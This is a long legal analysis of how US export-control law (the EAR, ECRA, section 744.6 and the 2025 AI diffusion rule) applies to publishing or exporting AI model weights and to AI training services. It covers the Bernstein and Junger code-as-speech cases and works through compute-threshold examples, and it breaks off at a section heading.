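Most other software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone publishes it. Under section 734.7, reproduced in the eCFR's *Published*, software or technology is published when the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and the publisher doesn't have to notify anyone.

BIS has made two exceptions to this exclusion. One is for encryption software, which must meet the conditions described above. The other is for files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. In both cases BIS was concerned with what a machine can do with the file. Model weights would fit that pattern, so BIS could try to add a third exception for them, but it has not.

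An open-weight model is one that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", according to an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026). Releasing a model on those terms normally takes its weights outside the EAR, but the developer's licence could change that. A licence that forbids users to pass on copies restricts further dissemination, so the weights may not count as published. A royalty on commercial products probably matters less, because the encryption rules treat source code as publicly available even when its owner charges one.

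Timing also matters, because a developer that plans to publish in June but sends the weights to a Taiwanese business partner in May is exporting unpublished technology, if weights are technology. Section 734.7 covers some early sharing, such as with journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the developer intends to publish, but it does not obviously cover commercial testing.

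A developer that publishes its weights cannot produce a full list of recipients. The hosting site may record some accounts or network addresses, but people who download the weights can repost them elsewhere or share them privately. The encryption rules address the same problem by exempting products obtained by "free and anonymous download" from the semiannual sales report. For published source code, the government asked only to be told where the code was. A similar notice for open weights could identify the model, its developer and the place and date of release, but not its users.

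Such a notice would also give officials little chance to prevent harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, points out that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by further training. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once a model is released, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious one, since publishing a large model does not give its users the hardware to run it. The other is the moment before release, when the developer still has the only copy. Requiring a licence then would be the most effective control on the weights themselves, but it would also raise the free speech problem that courts faced in the encryption cases.

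### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code in the programming language C, and later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. The department dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence in June 1995, after Bernstein sued.

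A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The Commerce Department then took over encryption controls, so Bernstein added it to the case. In August 1997, the court ruled against the new rules too. It barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program, but suspended the order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

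In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the decision by two votes to one, giving three reasons. First, programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the rules burdened scientific expression. Second, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the panel called "little better than no constraint at all". Third, the procedure gave applicants too little protection. Officials had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

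The panel also rejected the argument, which the government might use for AI, that a restriction burdens speech less if it applies only to exports. It held that the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak rather than a foreigner's right to listen. In any case, the rules defined "export" to include posting encryption code on websites that foreigners could reach, so they restricted speech to Americans too.

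Judge Bright, who supplied the majority's second vote, saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code is often not expressive, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, according to Internet Library, a website on internet law.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) and withdrew that opinion. Lawyers can still borrow the panel's reasoning, but it does not bind any court. This matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the leading developers are based.

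The other case did produce a lasting opinion. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on the course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. In 1997 he asked Commerce to classify his material. Officials decided that four of five programs were controlled. They let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but told him an electronic version would need a licence if it included controlled software.

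The district court held that the code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court accepted that source code also makes a computer do things, but held that the First Amendment still protects it and that this function affects only how far the government may regulate it.

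Junger still had not won the right to post the programs. The court proposed to judge the rules by intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". It accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found too little evidence to decide whether it did here. Because Commerce had relaxed the rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back so the district judge could consider the new version. It did not decide whether the government could require notice of published code.

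Writers on AI sometimes overstate these cases. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, claims that courts have consistently protected code as speech, so any prior restraint on publishing it faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. But the court in *Junger* applied a less demanding test, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*.

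### Are model weights speech?

Both courts stressed that people read source code, and the *Bernstein* panel distinguished it from object code. Weights are as hard to read as object code, so they do not convey their developer's ideas the way a few pages of C showed a programmer how Snuffle worked. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify government restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so they do not think the status of the weights settles the First Amendment question.

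The legal publication Lawfare has published articles on both sides. One uses *Bernstein* to argue against treating weights as speech. Another argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have "a clear claim to treatment as a form of pure speech", with the protection of strict scrutiny. The article concedes that this is contestable. The argument seems to go too far, since a file is not a statement by its developer merely because the developer made it from other people's statements.

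*Junger* supports a more modest argument that weights convey information to a small group of specialists, much as a score does to musicians. Researchers exchange weights and study them to learn how models store facts or reach answers. The comparison is imperfect because a musician can read a score directly, while researchers need software and experiments to interpret weights. On this reasoning, weights have a plausible claim to some protection, but a weaker one than source code has. Even if a court accepted the claim, the government could try to justify a restriction by showing what a dangerous model can do.

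Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. That looks prudent for the government too, because such a system might survive a later ruling that weights are speech. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints suggest that the protections would have to be clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and access to a court. ECRA provides little of this. Its grounds for control are still national security and foreign policy, and section 4821 exempts Commerce's decisions under the act from the ordinary federal provisions on judicial review.

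A reporting duty avoids most of these objections because officials who receive a report cannot refuse permission. A notice filed on the day of release would not delay publication. Some legal risk remains, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel statements. The law firm Goodwin called the old notice requirement for published encryption code "constitutionally suspect", though its opinion is not a court ruling.

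The risk is smaller for closed weights. Bernstein and Junger wanted to share their work with the public, but a company that sends secret weights to one foreign customer under a confidentiality agreement is not publishing anything. Its report would contain ordinary commercial facts.

### What could carry over to closed weights

The semiannual sales report would be the easiest to adapt. It already covers unpublished encryption source code, and closed weights resemble such code commercially because both are valuable files that the owner shares with a few chosen recipients. If a US laboratory sent its weights to a data centre operator in Japan, a similar rule could require the laboratory to report the operator's name and address, the model and the date. BIS could also adapt the duty to describe foreign products, so that the laboratory reported when a foreign company built the weights into its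 own product.

If BIS copied the encryption reporting rules for weights, the reports would not name foreign engineers who received the weights for internal use, because the encryption rules exempt them. The reports also might not identify the final holders if the Japanese operator passed the weights on. BIS could write stricter terms for weights, but the encryption reports would not be a precedent for those terms.

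The annual report could become a list of exported models, perhaps with the amount of computing power used to train each one. The government would learn about training runs late and incompletely. An encryption exporter reports a product only after exporting it, so a laboratory under the same rule could train a model in January, export it in December and report it the following February. A laboratory that kept all its models in the United States and did not share them with foreigners would report nothing. The technical submission for sensitive encryption products comes before the first export, but still after someone has built the product.

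This reporting system depends on a licence requirement. Encryption exporters file reports because ENC spares them from applying for licences, and BIS can suspend a company's use of ENC if the company fails to supply technical information about a product. Closed weights have been off the control list since November 2026, so to get similar reports on them, BIS would first have to control them again and then offer an exception to companies that report.

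Exporters must report mass-market encryption components, such as chips, even though these components are free of the special encryption controls. They become free of those controls only when the exporter classifies them under the ENC rules, and the report is part of that arrangement.

The notice for published code would be even harder to copy. It works because BIS excepted encryption from the general rule that published software is outside the EAR, and then let publishers remove their code from control by sending an email. BIS would need to write a similar exception for open weights, which it decided not to control in January 2025 because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". A new exception would also invite a free speech challenge, which a reporting requirement for closed weights would mostly avoid. BIS would be taking that risk to get a notice that it largely stopped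 requiring for encryption in 2021.

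## Controls on what US persons do, from weapons work to AI training

ECRA's second grant of power lets Commerce restrict what US persons do for certain weapons programmes and foreign services, even if they never send or reveal anything of American origin. An American engineer might advise a laboratory in Shanghai, or a cloud company might let a foreign customer train a model on chips in Oregon, without exporting anything. If export law restricts them at all, it will often do so through this power.

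### The listed subjects

Section 4812(a)(2) of the U.S. Code covers the activities of US persons, "wherever located", that relate to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military, security, or intelligence services.

The last entry originally read "foreign military intelligence services", which covered only military intelligence. On 23 December 2022 Congress inserted "security, or" before "intelligence". This made "military" a separate category, so the power now also extends to a foreign army's supply corps and a civilian spy agency.

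Section 4813(d) of the U.S. Code directs the government to require licences for this work. The requirement covers the movement of the listed items, even those that ECRA does not otherwise control, and "other activities that may support" their design, production, use or repair. But the list does not include foreign military, security or intelligence services, so the Bureau of Industry and Security needed another legal basis when it restricted work for military intelligence in January 2021. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) relied on section 4813(a)(16), which lets Commerce take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the act.

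The restrictions on weapons work are much older than ECRA. BIS introduced them in 1991, and a 1994 executive order required it to continue them. For years a US person needed a licence only if they knew their work would "directly assist" a weapons project. The 2021 rule, reprinted as GRACES.community's *Interim Final Rule, Export Control Reform Act* (2022), replaced "directly assist" with "support". BIS used the older test in its 2009 letter on cloud computing, so cloud providers now need a licence in more cases than the letter describes.

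### How section 744.6 works

The detailed rules are in section 744.6 of the EAR, reproduced in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. They apply to US citizens and permanent residents even when they are abroad, and to the foreign branches of US companies. They apply to a foreign engineer on a work visa only while the engineer is in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is not a US person, but its American managers are.

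A US person can "support" a listed activity in several ways. One is moving an item that is not subject to the EAR between foreign countries or within one, or facilitating such a movement. The broadest is "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the activity. The rule's examples include financing, storing, servicing and conducting negotiations. Training a model for somebody, or renting them the chips to do it, easily counts as a "service".

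As in the 2009 letter, "know" includes awareness of a high probability. The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A cloud salesman who sees that a customer's billing address is a naval base, and then deletes the end-use question from the order form, probably meets this definition.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on someone who lacks this knowledge. Under section 744.6(c) it can tell US persons that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for a listed end use or end user. It can do this by writing to one person, amending the regulations or publishing a separate notice. If an official gives the notice orally, a written version must follow within two working days.

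Section 744.6 does not apply where the State, Energy or Treasury Department already controls the activity. BIS must deny license applications for support that would make a material contribution to a listed weapons project, and it applies a presumption of denial to applications for support to military intelligence.

The regulations use only part of the statutory power:

| Subject in the statute | Section 744.6 in August 2026 | What BIS proposed in July 2024 |
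| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosive devices | Covered, except in a list of exempt countries | No change |
| Missiles | Covered in listed countries | No change |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Covered worldwide | No change |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Covered outside a group of partner countries | No change |
| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Not covered | Left to a separate rule |
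| Foreign military services | Only military intelligence, in listed countries | Add other military users and military production |
| Foreign security services | Not covered | Left to a separate rule |
| Foreign intelligence services | Only military intelligence, in listed countries | Add other intelligence users |

The countries listed for military intelligence are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those under the broadest US embargoes, such as Iran. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* reproduces the definitions. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. A military-intelligence end use covers only developing, producing, running or repairing munitions and similar military items that are intended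 to support such an organisation. An AI model that sorts intercepted messages may not be a munition, so a licence requirement would more often depend on who the user is.

### Advanced chip plants in China

BIS made its boldest use of this power in October 2022, as part of a wider set of controls on China's access to advanced chips. Many machines in Chinese chip plants come from Japan or Europe and may not be subject to the EAR, but Americans often sell, install or repair them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required US persons to get a licence before doing so in three situations:

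- The item would help develop or produce chips above a set technical level in China.
- The item was of a certain listed type, and the US person could not tell how advanced the plant's chips were.
- The item matched the new control-list entry for advanced chip-making equipment, or was related software or technology. In that case neither the user nor the purpose mattered.

The restriction covered shipping such items to or within China, facilitating the shipment, and servicing them there. It took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS released the rule.

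The statute does not list advanced chipmaking among its subjects, so BIS had to connect it to one that is listed. It argued that advanced chips supply the computing power to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It also argued that the ordinary knowledge test had stopped working in China, where the policy of military-civil fusion mixes civilian and military production so thoroughly that suppliers cannot tell who a chip is for. BIS then used its power to notify people that an activity "could involve" support for weapons, but it notified the whole public by amending the regulations.

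This is a long chain of inference, and most of the chips from such a plant might go into phones. The statute partly supports it, since section 4813(d) covers activities that "may support" weapons work. But the notice power in section 4813(e) applies if an activity "involves" such support, while the regulation uses the phrase "could involve". A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS had turned a power over specific weapons into a power over an industry. BIS would answer that nobody outside the Chinese government can separate the weapons work from the rest of the industry.

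An early client alert from ArentFox Schiff, *US Drops New Export Controls*, predicted that it would become very difficult, if not impossible, for US persons to do engineering research or technical support for Chinese chip companies. On 28 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the rule in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule*, which said the control applied to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment. Someone who only arranged the freight or prepared the invoices did not need a licence, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation.

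In the same document, BIS told suppliers to check public information, market data and customers' statements about end use. It treated each building as a separate plant. If a company made restricted chips in one building and older chips next door, a US person could service machines in the second building after checking that the work was for that building. If both production lines shared a building, the restriction covered the whole building. BIS also confirmed that it had allowed some companies to continue existing operations.

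In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule revised the package, extending related controls on chip plants from China and Macau to every country in Group D:5. The current US-person rule covers the same countries. It exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another D:5 country holds majority ownership. The exemption covers an American who services machines for a Dutch equipment maker but not one who works for a Chinese chip company.

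### The July 2024 proposal

After Congress widened the statute in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed using more of the authority it grants. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have required US persons to get a licence to support foreign military end users generally, the production of military items, and intelligence agencies outside the armed forces. It would also have extended a related control on exports to military users, which now covers a list of items and six countries, to every item subject to the EAR and to all D:5 countries and Macau.

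The current section 744.6 does not require a licence for an American to help a Chinese laboratory train a model to schedule fuel deliveries for the army, because the army's supply branch is not an intelligence organisation. The proposal would have required one. The State Department's separate rules on defence services might already do so.

BIS also proposed to write several exclusions into the definition of "support". They covered administrative services, the routine business of shipping lines and airlines (for the new military and intelligence restrictions only), some work for the US government, and activities relating to published information. BIS said the exclusion for published information was already its longstanding policy.

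The proposal was not final in late August 2026, two years after comments opened. The text of section 744.6 dated 13 August 2026 keeps the old structure, with military intelligence as its only entry for foreign services. The proposal would also delete the list of items for military users, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* shows that list still in force on 26 August.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

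On 13 May 2025 BIS applied these rules to AI. It had just decided to drop the diffusion rule, which contained its own warning sign for cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries or Macau. It then names three activities that may need a licence:

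- **Supplying chips.** Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a party such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- **Changing the use of chips already abroad.** A cloud provider has the chips, and their user or purpose changes so that they will train models for such a company.
- **Helping with the training.** A US person provides any support or service, knowing that it will or may assist training for such a company.

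The first two activities involve items subject to the EAR, but the third does not have to, so it could include renting out time on computers in the United States.

All three descriptions apply only if the person also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by or for military intelligence. Without this condition, which appears at the head of the list, each description would seem to restrict nearly all AI training for Chinese companies. Someone who trains a translation model for a Beijing software company, and has no reason to expect either use, does not need a licence under the statement. If the company mentions that a naval intelligence unit has ordered the model, that person does need one.

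The statement therefore adds little new law. BIS describes it as an update to earlier advisory opinions, and the licence requirements come from regulations that already existed. Its geographic description is broader than theirs, since Group D:5 contains more countries than the military-intelligence rule covers. The statement does establish that BIS regards AI training as a service that can count as support. It does not cover renting chips to run a finished model, though section 744.6 would still apply if the provider knew that the user was a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

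BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support the listed uses for D:5 parties, even if the company has broken no rule. Being listed makes it much harder for the company to buy American items. A cloud provider in Singapore with no American staff therefore has a reason to ask its Chinese customers questions that section 744.6 does not require it to ask.

### An American engineer and a Chinese laboratory

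Suppose a US citizen living in Singapore consults for a private AI laboratory in Shanghai. She helps its staff keep a large training run stable. She brings no files from earlier employers, because sharing an American company's unpublished technology could be an export or reexport regardless of how the laboratory used it.

She is a US person and her consulting is a service, so whether she needs a licence depends on what the model is for and what she knows. If the laboratory is building a shopping assistant, section 744.6 does not require a licence, however large the training run. If she knows that the Chinese army's signals intelligence branch will use the model, or that engineers will use it to design missiles, she needs a licence and should expect a refusal.

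The difficult cases are in between. The laboratory might refer to one customer only by a code name, while officers in uniform attend the demonstrations. If she asks her manager not to tell her who they are, BIS could treat that as wilful avoidance and conclude that she knew. Or the customer might be China's civilian intelligence ministry. The current military-intelligence rule does not cover work for the ministry, because it is not part of the armed forces, but Congress has let BIS restrict such work since 2022.

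She might reply that she only explains methods anyone can read in published papers. BIS's account of its longstanding policy gives her an argument, but the current text of section 744.6 states an exclusion for published information only in the chip-plant rules. Forwarding a paper is probably safe, but spending three months adapting its method to the signals branch's model looks more like a service to a military-intelligence user, and relying on the exclusion for that would be risky.

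BIS could settle the doubt by notifying her that her work needs a licence. Without that notice, she doesn't have to file anything in any of these cases unless she applies for a licence.

### An American cloud company and a Malaysian subsidiary

Suppose a US cloud company rents 2,000 advanced chips for 90 days to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet firm, which wants to train a model. If the chips are in Oregon, the company sends no hardware abroad, and under the 2009 letter, providing computing capacity is not an export. Section 744.6 still applies because the company is a US person performing a service.

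The company needs a licence under that section if it knows that the model will serve a listed weapons use or a covered military-intelligence user. The customer's Chinese ownership is a reason to look more carefully, but it does not by itself show either kind of use. The May 2025 statement leads to the same result, but with an extra uncertainty about its reference to training "for or on behalf of parties headquartered in" D:5 countries. That phrase clearly covers a subsidiary training a model for its parent in China. It less clearly covers a subsidiary training a model for Malaysian shops because the statement, unlike several chip rules, does not mention companies whose parent is headquartered in a D:5 country.

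A sale of the same chips, by contrast, would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, even if the company itself is elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023 and applies whether or not the chips are for military use. So for three years the subsidiary could rent computing power from chips that it could not buy without a licence.

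If the chips are in the cloud company's own data centre in Malaysia, the rules on items also matter. BIS's 2025 statement suggests that a change in who uses the chips can be an in-country transfer, which is hard to reconcile with its older view that remote computing is only a service. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule added a separate control on chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered groups.

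At 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, the rental would provide about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2025 weights control. Under section 744.6, whatever the size of the job, the company would need a licence if the user were a Chinese military-intelligence unit but not if it were an ordinary commercial customer.

### Could BIS require reports on training services?

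ECRA's power over the activities of US persons avoids two problems that a reporting rule faces under the power over exports. It does not require an item to move, and it applies to US persons both inside and outside the United States. It also covers services directly. If territory were the only obstacle to a duty to report AI training, BIS could rely on this power alone.

BIS also has a practical reason to want reports, because section 744.6 mostly depends on what a provider knows, and a provider that asks few questions may know little. BIS could invoke its general power to require information "necessary to carry out" the act and argue that it needs customers' names to find the few whose models serve a military-intelligence unit.

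This is most convincing where the rule covers Chinese and other D:5 customers. In 2022 BIS required licences for work at Chinese chip plants because the work could support weapons, even when the American involved could not tell. BIS could make a similar finding about large training jobs for companies headquartered in China, and it began to do so in its 2025 statement. If it can require permission for such a job, it should also be able to require a report on it, which is a lighter burden.

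Such a rule would still have the weaknesses of the 2022 rule, and might add another. Section 4813(d) does not mention military intelligence, so BIS would be using its general power over information to enforce a licence requirement that itself rests on a general clause. Basing the finding on missiles and nuclear weapons, which the section names, would be safer. The rule would also need to cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, or customers could avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

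Extending the duty to every foreign customer would be harder to defend. Most of the reports would concern businesses like a Canadian bank training a fraud detector, which has no visible connection to any listed subject. BIS could argue that Chinese buyers purchase through companies in friendly countries and that only a full list would reveal them. But it could mostly solve that problem by requiring providers to ask who ultimately owns each customer and report only the D:5 cases. Because this narrower rule would work nearly as well, the government would have difficulty showing that the broader one is "necessary."

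The best argument for controlling an American company's training of its own model in Texas rests on the entry for chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the entries for maritime nuclear projects and foreign services, it does not contain the word "foreign", and section 744.6 applies it to such weapons in any country. BIS could argue that training a sufficiently capable model relates to biological weapons because the model might help someone make one.

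That reading is too broad. The statute covers activities relating to *specific* weapons, and a general-purpose model in training has no connection to a particular weapon or to anyone trying to make one. The 2022 rule at least concerned plants in a country whose government was known to be building nuclear weapons and missiles. If a general ability to help make weapons were enough, the statute would also cover makers of laboratory equipment and ordinary computers, and its list of subjects would hardly limit anything. A company training its own model is also not supplying a training service to anyone. BIS would have a much stronger case for requiring a report once a company had evidence that a particular user was working on a biological weapon, but that report would concern a user and would usually come after training.

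BIS could also obtain reports indirectly, much as it does for encryption, by requiring a licence for large training jobs for D:5 customers and then exempting providers that report each job. At present section 744.6 allows no licence exceptions for weapons-related support or for the chip-plant controls, but BIS wrote that restriction and could amend it. BIS already collects similar information from companies that want to sell chips. Under a rule of 15 January 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), applicants for certain chip licences must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent companies are. A cloud company that rents out chips it already has in Oregon is not applying for such a licence, so BIS would first have to require a licence for the rental itself.

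## The January 2025 AI diffusion rule and closed model weights

BIS has put model weights on the control list only once, in January 2025, when its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, created an entry for them. The rule also set quotas for advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but BIS dropped the rule just before then, so nobody had to apply for a licence under the entry. Anyone drafting a new control on weights would have to settle the same questions, such as how to measure a training run and which foreign companies may hold the resulting weights.

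The Bureau of Industry and Security based the rule on the power under ECRA to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Its statement of legal authority does not mention the power over US persons' activities, although part of the rule concerned cloud services.

BIS also had to fit the control to ECRA's policy section, which protects both national security and American leadership in technology. It argued that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that people who hold the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. But it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore required a licence for exports to every country, but made an exception for companies from countries it trusted.

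### Why BIS counted operations

BIS wanted to control the most capable models, but a control list needs a property that an exporter can check. BIS chose the number of operations used in training, which it called "a reasonable proxy" for performance. Research had shown that performance depends largely on the number of parameters (another word for weights) and the amount of training data and compute. Developers also set a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell early whether a model will cross a threshold.

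The consensus the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described holds for "a fixed model architecture", so two models with different designs can differ widely in ability even if they were trained with the same number of operations. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to Perkins Coie, the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of January 2025, so the entry covered no model that existed when BIS wrote it.

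Published weights are generally outside the EAR anyway, but BIS gave policy reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. Independent researchers use open weights to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a hostile government has no reason to steal a model when it can download a better one.

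### Counting a training run

The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. "Parameters" meant any value the model learns in training. The operation count included pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and all later training such as fine-tuning. It excluded collecting and curating the data.

BIS illustrated the count with a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O parameters. Training the layer on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations, which matches the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

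Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. This can make a new model look cheaper than it was, because much of the computation went into the older one. BIS wrote a special test for such synthetic data. It applied when more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, and it had two consequences:

- The developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data.
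- If the weights of the generating model were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training that model.

Where several closed models had supplied the data, the developer added the training of the largest one only. No operation counted twice.

Suppose a US developer trains Heron, a closed model with 400 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on another trillion. Egret, an older closed model, generated 4.5 trillion of these 31 trillion tokens, or about 15%. The developer trained Egret, which has 600 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because it does not require calculating corrections to the parameters, as training does.

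| Step | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training Heron | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 7.20 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning Heron | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.24 × 10^25 |
| Generating text with Egret | 2 × (6 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^12) | 0.54 × 10^25 |
| Training Egret | 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) | 4.32 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 12.30 × 10^25 |

Heron's own training took only 7.4 × 10^25 operations, but the total is 1.23 × 10^26, so the entry covers Heron. If Egret had written 3 trillion of the tokens, its share would have been just under 10%, and neither of the last two steps would have counted. If Egret's weights had been public, the developer would have added only the operations used to generate the text, and Heron's total would have been about 8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

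An outsider who knew the size of Heron and of its training data could not have worked this out, because the result depends on where the data came from, which usually only the developer knows. It is also somewhat unclear how the notes to the entry apply to a common method in which a model attempts problems and learns from graded attempts. Under the notes, different versions of a model count as one data-generating model, so the operations spent on the attempts probably count once such data passes 10%, but BIS did not discuss the method by name.

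### Closed models built on open ones

A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS did not want to control every such model, so it exempted those with only modest extra training.

The test depended on the number of operations, here called R, needed to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model derived from an open one fell under the entry only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of R, whichever was higher. A quarter of R is the higher figure only when R is above 10^26.

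Suppose that R is 8 × 10^25 and a developer starts with an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer adds 2.8 × 10^25 operations of private training, for a total of 1.18 × 10^26. A quarter of R is 2 × 10^25, so the limit is 2.5 × 10^25. The extra training exceeds that limit, so the entry covers the new model.

Readers of the law firms' summaries could have reached other answers. Perkins Coie took the quarter as a share of the total training, which would make the limit 2.95 × 10^25 and the model exempt. ArentFox Schiff took it as a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. That comes closer, but it gives too high a limit when R is above 10^26 and the open model's developer trained it wastefully.

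BIS added to the confusion by giving the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, the rule's explanatory introduction. If the developer had added only 2.2 × 10^25 operations, the new model would have been exempt under the entry, which is the legally binding text, but not under the preamble.

The same reference number, R, could also take other closed models off the list, because the entry did not cover any model trained with fewer than R operations, even one that its developer had trained from scratch. If someone had published an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations would have dropped off the list. Stronger open models could raise R in this way, but BIS specified that better algorithms should not lower it. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have released weaker American models from control by publishing a stronger one. A reporting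 duty tied to this entry would also have stopped covering those models, including their later transfers between foreign companies.

An exporter could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, if they had issued any. It could also ask BIS for a classification.

### Who needed a licence

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including close allies. Its one exemption for deemed exports also covered releases to foreign staff abroad. A company needed no licence to share weights with its "permanent regular employees" if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of 19 places. These were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten European Union countries: France,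 Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

The exemption depended on the employer rather than the employee's nationality. A San Francisco laboratory would not have needed a licence to share the weights with a Chinese engineer in a permanent job, but it would have needed one for an Italian contractor who did not count as a permanent regular employee.

The only presumption for licence applications in the binding text is in section 742.6(b)(14), under which BIS would presume denial if the end user or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed places. The preamble gives two other versions, one that applies a presumption of denial to every application and one that adds a presumption of approval for the listed places. ArentFox Schiff reported the version with a presumption of approval, while Perkins Coie and King & Spalding's *Department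 of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) gave only the presumption in the binding text.

The disagreement would rarely have mattered, because most companies from the listed places could use Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only licence exception that covered model weights.

| Who would receive the weights, and where | Result under the regulation |
| --- | --- |
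| A British company, in London | Exception AIA, if storage is secure |
| A British company, in Brazil | Exception AIA, if storage is secure |
| A British company, in China | Licence needed, no presumption stated |
| A Brazilian company, in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A Brazilian company's subsidiary, in London | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The location of a company's headquarters therefore mattered more than where it kept the weights, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, where it could not use the exception. An American laboratory could also have used the exception to keep weights in its own data centre in Brazil.

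### Storing weights abroad

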